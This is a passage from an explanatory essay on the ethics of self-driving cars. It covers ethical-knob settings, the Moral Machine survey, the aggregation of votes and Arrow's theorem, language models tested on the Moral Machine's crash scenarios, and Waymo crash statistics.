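Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, gives a version of the argument with three people in two cars. Under a mandatory rule that minimises deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both cars have selfish settings and chance decides which car's occupants die, the average is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 deaths. Someone equally likely to be any of the three has a one-in-three chance of dying under the mandatory rule and a one-in-two chance under selfish settings.

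Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should prescribe one setting for all cars. They reduce this setting to a single maxim, which Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

### How realistic the payoffs are

The game assumes that Johanna and Karl are equally likely to be the pedestrian, but real people differ greatly in how much time they spend in cars and on foot. Suppose Johanna drives everywhere and would be the passenger in 90% of these crashes. If everyone's car is impartial, her risk is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. If everyone's car is egoist, it is 0.1 × 80% = 8%. She is safer with egoist cars, as is anyone who would be the passenger more than 80% of the time. Karl, who would be the passenger 10% of the time, faces a 2% risk with impartial cars and a 72% risk with egoist ones. A mandatory impartial setting therefore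 no longer benefits them both. It protects people who walk from people who drive, which may be a better argument for it, but that argument appeals to fairness rather than to Johanna's own interests.

The payoffs also count only each person's own survival. By choosing egoist in the original game, Johanna reduces her risk by ten points and raises Karl's by 40. She will therefore prefer the impartial setting if she cares about Karl's life more than a quarter as much as her own. Krügel's German participants seem to have been people of this kind, since they accepted some risk for others. But Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of respondents said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. If drivers vary this much, only some would turn the knob to egoist.

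Insurance premiums could also change the payoffs. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoist settings, because those settings make the insurer more likely to have to compensate someone. A high enough premium would remove Johanna's temptation without a ban. But rich passengers could still afford to put themselves first, which is not the outcome Gogoll and Müller wanted.

A bigger omission is that people can refuse to buy the car. Feess and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyse the trade-off this creates for a regulator. Requiring self-driving cars to minimise harm in each crash makes people less willing to adopt them, even though they crash less often than human drivers. Suppose a town has 100 road deaths a year with human drivers, and would have 10 if every car were self-driving and egoist, or 8 if all were self-driving and impartial. If 60% of cars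 are self-driving and egoist, there will be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 deaths. If a mandatory impartial setting cuts the share of self-driving cars to 20%, there will be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 8 = 81.6. With these invented numbers, the mandatory setting saves lives only if the share stays above about 59%.

The sixth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues makes that fear plausible, since the requirement cut the median likelihood of buying from 59 to 21. But they warned that the issue was still new to the public and that the opinions they measured might not last. The survey also described the sacrifice in detail, whereas few buyers will study how their car would behave in a crash they will almost certainly never have. For the same reason, many passengers might never touch an ethical knob, and the factory setting would then determine what the car does in most of these crashes.

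### Whose decision it is

The philosopher Jason Millar defends letting the passenger choose on different grounds. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he describes a self-driving car approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road. A child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill its passenger.

Millar thinks this problem has no correct answer for designers to install in every car. For the passenger it resembles an end-of-life decision, and doctors do not make those for their patients. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether staff should try to restart her heart. Doctors who imposed their own answer would be paternalistic, and Millar thinks designers who impose one on passengers are too. A very old passenger might always choose to die for a child, and an animal lover might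 choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer. Knowing how to build the car gives designers no authority over such choices.

Hospitals ask for consent only when a decision is serious enough. Millar suggests that designers use a similar test to decide which choices belong to the passenger, so that cars don't question their owners about every conceivable crash.

The comparison with medicine is weak because a patient who refuses treatment risks her own life, whereas a passenger who chooses the egoist setting is also deciding about the child's. People on a pavement or a crossing have not agreed to anybody's setting. Bracanović illustrates this objection about consent with a pizza delivery. A customer may assume that the person delivering the pizza agrees to be useful in that way, but not that this person agrees to be run over so that the customer's car avoids hitting a truck.

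Bracanović adds, following Kant, that the egoist passenger uses these people merely as a means. That seems true only in some crashes. A car that runs into someone to slow itself down is using that person, but a car that hits a child in a tunnel entrance is not, because it would have done better if the child had not been there. The point about consent applies either way.

This objection does not apply equally to every setting. A passenger who turns the knob towards altruism takes on extra risk herself, and the child hardly needs to consent to being spared. Millar's argument is therefore much more convincing for the altruist half of the knob, which German law seems to leave open, than for the egoist half, which many of Bonnefon's participants wanted to buy.

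The child has not consented to a mandatory setting either. Bracanović imagines a committee that can freeze time before each crash to decide whom to sacrifice. If the committee never consulted the people involved, it would wrong them as much as a selfish passenger would, and Bracanović thinks the same is true of a state that fixes the setting. Pedestrians can at least vote on a law, but not on the setting a stranger chooses. In the book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". Bracanović rejects such appeals to democracy because a majority can be wrong, for example about capital punishment.

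Bracanović's own solution is to have no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rule that picks one life over another. But a car without such a rule will still hit somebody, and if it brakes in its lane, the people in that lane did not agree to be hit either.

### Personal preferences within the law

A more modest way to respect passengers' values is to apply them only where the law leaves the choice open. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this area soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the existing rules require, without breaking or evading them. He distinguishes it from hard ethics, which helps to make or shape the law. In Germany, a passenger's preference for altruism would belong to soft ethics, and a preference for egoism would have no effect.

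Software must learn such preferences before it can follow them. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a questionnaire with 13 everyday scenarios. In one, the queueing machine at a post office breaks down as you are leaving, a clerk begins writing numbers by hand, and you have to decide whether to stay and help. People answer yes or no, then rate from 1 to 5 how much four things mattered: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their own experience, and respect for the law.

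Donati and colleagues treat the answers as evidence of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency that appears in certain conditions, as a fragile glass breaks when dropped. A person can have one tendency when alone in the car and another when her grandson is with her, so a list of dispositions can represent her better than a single knob setting.

To predict what someone would want in a new situation, the software groups scenarios by which of the four considerations are at stake. Each consideration is either at stake or not, which gives 16 groups, and a preference found in one scenario is supposed to hold throughout its group. That is a strong assumption for crashes, because a person's willingness to give up ten minutes to help a clerk reveals very little about whether she would give up her life for a cyclist.

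The method also has to discard answers that make no sense, such as when a person helps the clerk but says that the consequences for others hardly mattered. Donati and colleagues assume a function that can recognise such answers and leave building it to future work. In another scenario, the person must say whether they would steal ripe fruit from an unguarded private park. A yes may reveal a disposition to defy the law, which soft ethics cannot put into practice.

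*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for a less dangerous conflict. A robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a toilet, when Bob, an elderly man, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Each user's profile ranks, from 1 to 5, how much priority various people deserve in that setting.

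The robot adds up the ranks that apply to each request, once using each user's profile. Alice's profile gives 4 to people with small children, 3 to people in a hurry and 2 to the elderly, so her request scores 7 and Bob's scores 2. Bob's profile gives the same groups 5, 3 and 4, so Alice's request scores 8 and his scores 4. Alice's request scores higher under both profiles, so the robot continues to the toilet. To protect privacy, the robot compares the requests by revealing one fact at a time. Under Bob's profile, revealing only that Alice has a small child is enough to put her request ahead, since 5 is more than 4. If no request ever scores higher under both profiles, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. The law takes precedence over every profile.

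A car could not settle a crash in this way. The robot responded within 1.5 seconds in simulation, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in that time. The car would also have no profile for the pedestrian. The profiles rank people by age and disability, which German law forbids a car to do when it has to choose between lives. Under that law, the car could not give children the extra weight that Habla's Swedish respondents gave them.

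Soft ethics has more scope in ordinary driving, where a car constantly makes lawful choices about risk. *All things equal*, an interview study with experts on autonomous vehicles, mentions a Google patent for a car that positions itself within its lane to reduce its own risk. A car that moves away from a lorry on its left may come closer to a cyclist on its right. A passenger could reasonably ask it to leave the cyclist more room, even if that puts her nearer the lorry.

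## The Moral Machine and the attempt to find a common rule

If passengers should not each choose their own rule, perhaps the public could choose one together. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked what the car should do. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

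Every scenario had two outcomes, staying on course or swerving, and someone died in both. In one scenario, staying on course killed two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving killed the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred and could not choose to have the car decide at random.

A session contained 13 scenarios, in which the software varied nine attributes. Twelve scenarios tested six of these attributes, two for each: the victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth was entirely random. The other three attributes were whether a group would die if the car stayed on course or if it swerved, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

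Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older one. One group had to survive, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The table gives all nine preferences. The figures for age and staying on course come from Awad and colleagues, and the rest are rounded values from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024).

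| Preference | Difference in probability | How often respondents chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | 80% |
| Younger people over older | 0.49 | 75% |
| People crossing legally over illegally | 0.3 to 0.4 | 65 to 70% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.3 | 65% |
| Fit people over less fit | 0.2 | 60% |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 55% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% |
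| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues also compared 130 countries and found that they fell into three groups, each with similar answers within it. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also cared less about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and fit people. Respondents in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

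These are mostly differences of degree. Almost half a million respondents described their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics divided them into groups with opposite preferences. But a difference of degree can reverse a car's decision when two preferences conflict. Suppose people in two countries prefer to spare the young and to save more lives, and a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. If people in the first country count a child's life as equal to 1.5 elderly lives and people in the second count it as 2.5, the first group will want the car to hit the child and the second will want it to hit the elderly people.

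### Turning the answers into a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to build a system that could make the choice. They argued that software can combine people's opinions even when philosophers cannot agree on the right principles. They intended it only for crashes that no technical measure could avoid and no legal constraint could settle, which would include cases of legal parity. It works in four steps:

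1. People compare pairs of outcomes, each described by features such as the number and ages of the victims. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people.
2. For each person, the software learns a set of weights on these features that gives higher scores to the outcomes she preferred.
3. It averages everyone's weights to produce a single set.
4. In a crash, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

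The model allows for inconsistent answers by adding a random error to each score. If one outcome scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that a randomly chosen voter will prefer it about 84% of the time.

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system largely avoids this problem. The outcome with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most of the common voting rules meet these conditions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) proposes further properties that a good rule for this system should have.

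Averaging people's weights can lead to a different decision from counting their votes. Suppose a car must kill either its passenger or two pedestrians. Two voters give every death a weight of 1, so they would sacrifice the passenger. A third gives the passenger's death a weight of 6 and each pedestrian's a weight of 1, so they would sacrifice the pedestrians. The average weight on the passenger's death is (1 + 1 + 6) / 3 = 2.67, which is more than the pedestrians' total of 2. A car using the averages would therefore hit the pedestrians, even though two of the three voters would sacrifice the passenger.

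### What averaging does to a minority

One remedy is to scale everyone's weights so that nobody gains influence by using larger numbers. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) assumed such scaling in their analysis of the system and found that averaging then favours the majority. They imagined a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and asked how often the minority would get its way when the groups disagreed.

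A minority of 30% might expect to win 30% of these disputes. The table applies their formulas to a minority of that size, on the assumption that everyone answers honestly.

| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One-third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Two-thirds | 21% |
| Five-sixths | 13% |

The minority loses influence as the disagreement grows, so it has the least say when it probably cares most about having one.

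The result is worse for the minority if people answer strategically. Suppose the system considers only how many lives an outcome saves and whether the car stays in its lane. The majority, 70% of people, cares only about saving lives, so its honest weights are 1 and 0. The other 30% report weights of 0 and 1. The honest average is 0.7 for saving lives and 0.3 for staying in lane. But the majority can pretend to dislike staying in lane and report weights of 0.90 and −0.43. The average for staying in lane then becomes 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is almost zero, so the minority's view has no effect.

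Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. Both groups may keep adjusting their reports, but if they reach a point where neither can gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 30%, such a point exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86% of choices.

Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since their answers weren't going to determine how any car behaved. They would have more reason if a government announced that it would use the results to set rules for cars. Real groups are also less uniform than those in the model, though Feffer and colleagues expect the problem to persist when opinions within a group vary.

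Other ways of combining the weights also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Another method picks one person at random and follows her preferences. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. It would also be hard to explain to a victim's family that the car had followed the moral views of a randomly chosen stranger.

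### Three users and three rules

People could instead vote directly on the rule. Suppose three users, Mira, Tomas and Leila, have to choose one rule for all their cars. Their options are to protect the passenger, minimise deaths or choose at random.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Protect the passenger | Minimise deaths | Choose at random |
| Tomas | Minimise deaths | Choose at random | Protect the passenger |
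| Leila | Choose at random | Protect the passenger | Minimise deaths |

All three rankings are reasonable. Mira drives her children to school, and if the car can't put them first, she at least wants it to save as many people as possible. Tomas cycles everywhere and thinks a lottery would be fairer to him than a car that favours its passenger. Leila objects above all to counting people against each other, so she would rather the car protect its passenger than save the greater number.

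Mira and Leila prefer protecting the passenger to minimising deaths. Mira and Tomas prefer minimising deaths to choosing at random. Tomas and Leila prefer choosing at random to protecting the passenger. Every rule therefore loses to another by two votes to one.

If the three users vote between two of the rules, and then between the winner and the third rule, the order of the votes decides the result.

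| First vote | Winner of the first vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger or minimise deaths | Protect the passenger | Choose at random |
| Minimise deaths or choose at random | Minimise deaths | Protect the passenger |
| Choose at random or protect the passenger | Choose at random | Minimise deaths |

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the rule. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, because each rule gets three points.

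Each of these users knows which rule they think is best, so none of them faces a dilemma. Only the group lacks an answer, and more reflection by any one user might not change the cycle.

Noothigattu and colleagues' system cannot represent such a cycle. Its summary gives each outcome a single average score and predicts that most people will prefer the one with the higher score. Scores can always be ranked from highest to lowest, so the summary hides any cycle in real voters' preferences. A planner's weighted sum similarly hides the fact that some options are incommensurable.

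### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that take the rankings of two or more people over three or more options and produce a group ranking. The group ranking may contain ties but not cycles. No such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
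- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever anyone else thinks.

Majority voting fails because it produces no usable ranking when the users' preferences form a cycle. Awarding points always produces a ranking, but it breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose three users rank protecting the passenger first, minimising deaths second and choosing at random last. Two others rank minimising deaths first, choosing at random second and protecting the passenger last. With two points for first place, one for second and none for last, protecting the passenger gets 6 points and minimising deaths gets 7. If those two users move choosing at random to last place, protecting the passenger gets 8 points and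 wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is better than minimising deaths.

An ethical knob lets each passenger alone choose her car's ethical setting. This avoids the theorem because it requires no group ranking, but it gives pedestrians no say in the choice.

The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, because majority voting then meets all the conditions. Each Moral Machine scenario had two outcomes, so no single scenario could produce a cycle. A cycle can appear only when someone combines the answers into a ranking of three or more outcomes or rules.

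The theorem also does not show that every group will disagree in this way. Suppose Mira, Tomas and Leila are choosing a setting for a shared knob, and each prefers settings closer to their own favourite. If their favourites are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, then 0.5 beats any other setting by at least two votes to one. Cycles cannot arise when people's preferences are arranged along a single line like this. They can arise when people disagree about what kind of rule a car should follow, as they did over the three rules.

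Arrow's conditions also require that the method use only rankings. Averaging weights uses how strongly people feel, so the theorem does not directly rule it out. But averaging requires a weight of 6 to mean the same thing to one person as to another, and people's clicks on pictures in a survey give little evidence of that.

Arrow's theorem shows that no general procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into an acceptable common ranking. It does not address which ranking is morally correct, so minimising deaths could be the correct rule even if it lost every vote. A society can still adopt a common rule, but it has to defend its choice of procedure as well as the rule.

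### What the answers can support

Even a perfect voting method would depend on the quality of the answers. Far more people answered the Moral Machine than the two raters who trained the Ethical Decision Head, but they had chosen to visit the website. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample does not necessarily represent any country's population and that policymakers should not treat the results as final. They are somewhat reassured that the answers match other evidence. For example, people in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give answers closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the answers are more than noise, but it does not show what people who never visited the website would have chosen.

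The scenarios also treated it as certain who was a child, who was a doctor, and who would die. A real planner might have to compare a 10% chance of killing a child with a 20% chance of killing an elderly woman, but the survey included no such comparisons.

The differences in the table of preferences cannot fill this gap, because they do not measure how much more people value one life than another. If everyone valued a younger person's life only slightly more than an older person's and answered consistently, they would spare the younger person every time, and the difference would be 1, the largest possible. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about a system for allocating kidneys. A 0.9 probability that people prefer a young patient to an old one does not mean that society values the young patient nine times as much.

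Even the order of the preferences depends partly on the design. In the main results, scenarios about age always set younger people against older ones. The website later added scenarios in which the two groups were similar. If these had counted equally, Awad and colleagues expect that the figures for age, gender, fitness, status and species would have halved, while those for legality, swerving and passengers would have risen. That would have put age at about 0.25 and made crossing legally seem more important.

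The website also asked people what the car should do, not which car they would ride in, and people often answer those questions differently.

### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine gave respondents no way to say that gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this affected people's answers, using 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants had to choose, for example, whether cars should be programmed to save women or men, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

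When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more people or fewer.

A forced choice can therefore make a slight preference look like a policy people want. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

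Their wording was open to challenge, though, because the options that favoured one group mentioned killing the other, while the equal-treatment option did not mention killing. In a second survey, they replaced that option with a car that decides who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it, including 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status. In a third survey, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of victims to one that also considered age, gender and status.

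In their reply, Awad and colleagues point out that the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also note that someone could describe equal treatment as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people, which sounds much less attractive. Respondents who wanted cars to ignore age could also have ignored it themselves, for example by always keeping the car on course. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results.

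Their best evidence comes from a page that visitors could open after finishing a session. It had a slider for each attribute, and leaving a slider in the middle meant treating the two groups equally. Among 585,531 users, the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status was equality, although the same users had favoured people of higher status in the scenarios. For age, most answers still favoured saving the young.

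Each slider started near the preference that the software had inferred from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. Awad and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at users who had moved the slider in question, and they found the same pattern.

The two groups of researchers agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both found that most people, when given the option, say cars should not consider gender, fitness or social status, and both found strong support for saving more lives. They disagree mainly about age. German law already forbids cars from considering age when choosing between lives, and Awad and colleagues warn that a government with such a policy should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

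### Language models and the same crashes

Ahmad and Takemoto put the Moral Machine's scenarios to 52 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They tested most of the models on 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", so they could not ask for equal treatment either.

Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the same nine preferences for each model as for people, then measured the overall distance between the two sets. A model that differed from people by 0.2 on every preference would have a distance of 0.6. The GPT-4 models were closest, at 0.6 to 0.8, and the largest Llama models were at 0.7 to 0.8. Two small Gemma 2 models were at about 2.0, partly because they preferred to save fewer people. Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be closer to people, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones.

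Models that were good at the same everyday tasks could make opposite choices about whom to save. The table shows how they chose between pedestrians and passengers.

| Who answered | Difference in favour of pedestrians | How often they spared the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.4 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 | −0.7 | 15% |
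| Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 | 0.7 | 85% |

Ahmad and Takemoto also found that many models had more extreme preferences than people. GPT-4 saved the larger group at least 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. Ahmad and Takemoto consider this rigidity a problem, but they compare one model with an average across many people. If four-fifths of people always saved the larger group and the rest never did, the average would be 80%, even though every individual was rigid.

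Distance from the human average does not measure moral error either. Later versions of GPT-3.5 were almost neutral about age, which moved them further from that average. Yet German law requires neutrality about age, and most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted it.

The same model can also give different answers when it is told to adopt different personas. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer as, for example, a very religious person or someone with a PhD. Political identity affected GPT-4o most. Its answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, and as a progressive it switched from favouring people of higher status to favouring those of lower status. Nearly a fifth of the decisions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 differed from human ones.

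A model that changes its answers when told to play a different person is, to some extent, following instructions. It is more worrying that GPT-4o played some of the parts badly. Real conservatives and progressives had given similar answers on the Moral Machine. GPT-4o's answers as a progressive were 1.16 away from those of real progressives, while its answers with no assigned identity were only 0.85 away from the average respondent's. It seems to have exaggerated a political stereotype, so a designer could not safely use it in place of a survey of the people it was imitating.

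Training can shift the answers too. Lu and colleagues found that before they retrained GPT-4o on economic games, it consistently put other people ahead of itself, even when the scenario placed its own family in the car. They suggest this may come from training it to be helpful and harmless.

The newest models in these comparisons date from 2024, and even the February 2026 version of Lu and colleagues' paper relies on GPT-4o. More recent models may be more consistent.

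Disagreement among models does not show that a crash is a genuine dilemma, because some of the models may be wrong, as some people may be. Agreement would not show that there was a right answer either, since models trained on similar text could share the same mistake. But the disagreement matters to anyone who might let a language model choose between victims. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers, and a later version favored pedestrians just as strongly. A carmaker that relied on such a model could reverse its rule for fatal crashes by installing a software update, without anyone deciding to change it.

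## Driverless taxis on public roads

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged software-generated crashes. Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to ask how often anything similar happens on real streets. By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

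| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where its taxis operate, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. It includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

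Some features of this comparison favour the taxis. The human average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones, and many of the taxis are empty, so fewer people are at risk. Waymo also marks a crash's severity as unknown if it doesn't get the police report in time, so there may have been more than three serious crashes. On the other hand, it adjusts the human figures for unreported crashes only in the "any injury" category, although people probably fail to report some crashes in the other categories too.

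Waymo's cars still haven't driven far enough for a comparison of death rates with human drivers. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites a national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, at which about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance. An earlier Waymo study had the same difficulty with rare events. It found 85% fewer serious crashes, but some of its other results were not statistically significant, according to Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025).

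Independent researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The judgement is subjective, and the result applies only to Waymo.

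Hölzer worried that a fall in total crashes might hide a shift of harm from people in cars to pedestrians. So far the opposite seems to have happened. In Waymo's comparison, crashes that injure a pedestrian make up about 9% of the total for human drivers but only 4% of the total for Waymo's cars.

These figures record who got hurt but not what else the car could have done, so they don't show how many crashes involved a dilemma. The 64 crashes suggest that few could have involved a choice between people. Waymo's car was stationary before 28 of them, and only five involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

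Crash totals also omit errors that hurt nobody. In November 2026 NHTSA began checking whether a software update had stopped Waymo's taxis from driving past stopped school buses. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

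### The claim that cars will never have to choose

The engineer David Twohig headed the Future Automotive team at Waymo, according to The Intercooler's *David Twohig*. He thinks the dilemma is a myth. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) ("Self-Driving Cars Will Never Choose Who Must Live and Die"), he argues that a self-driving car should in theory never be in a situation where it cannot prevent a crash.

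Engineers have been making similar claims for a decade. Techdirt ran a piece in 2016 titled *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem', They've Already Screwed Up*. They had some reason to be impatient, since an influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation, as Bryant Walker Smith recalled on Robohub. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) added that coverage of such thought experiments might be making the public distrust the cars.

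The engineering case starts with speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a car slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead and both cars brake at once, the slower car stops halfway, while the faster one hits the person at about 26 km/h.

Software that monitors the road continuously can also brake earlier. Lin objected that hard braking is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind, but there is no sign yet that Waymo's taxis endanger the vehicles behind them in this way. Teoh and colleagues found that the taxis were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although there were only 13 such crashes, so the true difference could be zero.

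When a driverless taxi's software cannot determine what to do, the taxi can often stop, provided there is still time. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo taxis waited at junctions for confirmation from remote staff, who could not keep up with the requests. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, points out that nobody was hurt, although the taxis got in other drivers' way.

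The remaining engineering argument is that a car has too little information to rank victims. Goodall gives the example of software that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run out if so, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. The software can't tell whether she is a doctor. But it can calculate a 63% chance that somebody will run into the car's path and a 2% chance that something is in its blind spot, and it still needs some way to weigh one danger against the other. So the lack of information rules out the Moral Machine's comparisons of age and status, but not the question of whose risk to reduce.

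Twohig's claim is too strong as it stands. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, but failed to avoid 18% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

A crash that the car cannot prevent does not necessarily involve a choice between victims. The claim that such choices are extremely rare is much more plausible than the claim that they never happen. The crash figures are consistent with such choices being rare, but they can't show that there are none. If a car faced one genuine dilemma in every billion miles, there would be about a three-in-four chance that Waymo's taxis had not yet faced any. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to Waymo, so if driverless cars did all of that driving, they would face about 3,200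 dilemmas a year.

Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) responds to Waymo's statement that it had a "plan" for the day one of its cars killed someone. It argues that people should be planning for a world in which no car kills anyone. That is a good aim for a city, but the software still needs instructions in the meantime.

### Risk in ordinary driving

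Goodall disagrees with critics of the trolley problem who conclude that the ethics of automated driving is a waste of time, but he accepts most of engineers' objections to the problem itself. They say that it offers only two options, that its outcomes are certain, and that hardly any driver can remember facing such a choice. A driver who swerves slightly to avoid a jaywalker takes on a small risk to protect a stranger, even if she does so instinctively. Once engineers program that response, any imbalance in the risks will eventually cause crashes.

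In this example, a car is overtaking a cyclist on its right while a lorry drives alongside on its left. The car has 2.2 metres of free space to divide between them, and the law allows all four positions in the table. The numbers are invented and are based on three assumptions: each extra 20 centimetres of space on one side halves the chance of a collision on that side, half of collisions with a cyclist seriously injure the cyclist, and a tenth of collisions with a lorry seriously injure the car's passenger. Results are per 10 million overtakings.

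| Room for the cyclist | Room for the lorry | Collisions | Cyclists seriously injured | Passengers seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 9 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 m | 0.8 m | 6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.6 m | 0.6 m | 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A planner that protects its passenger leaves the cyclist one metre of clearance. A planner that minimises collisions rates 1.2 and 1.4 metres equally, although twice as many cyclists are injured at 1.2. A planner that minimises serious injuries leaves 1.6 metres, where the total of such injuries is 1.3, but at that distance the passenger bears more of the risk than the cyclist.

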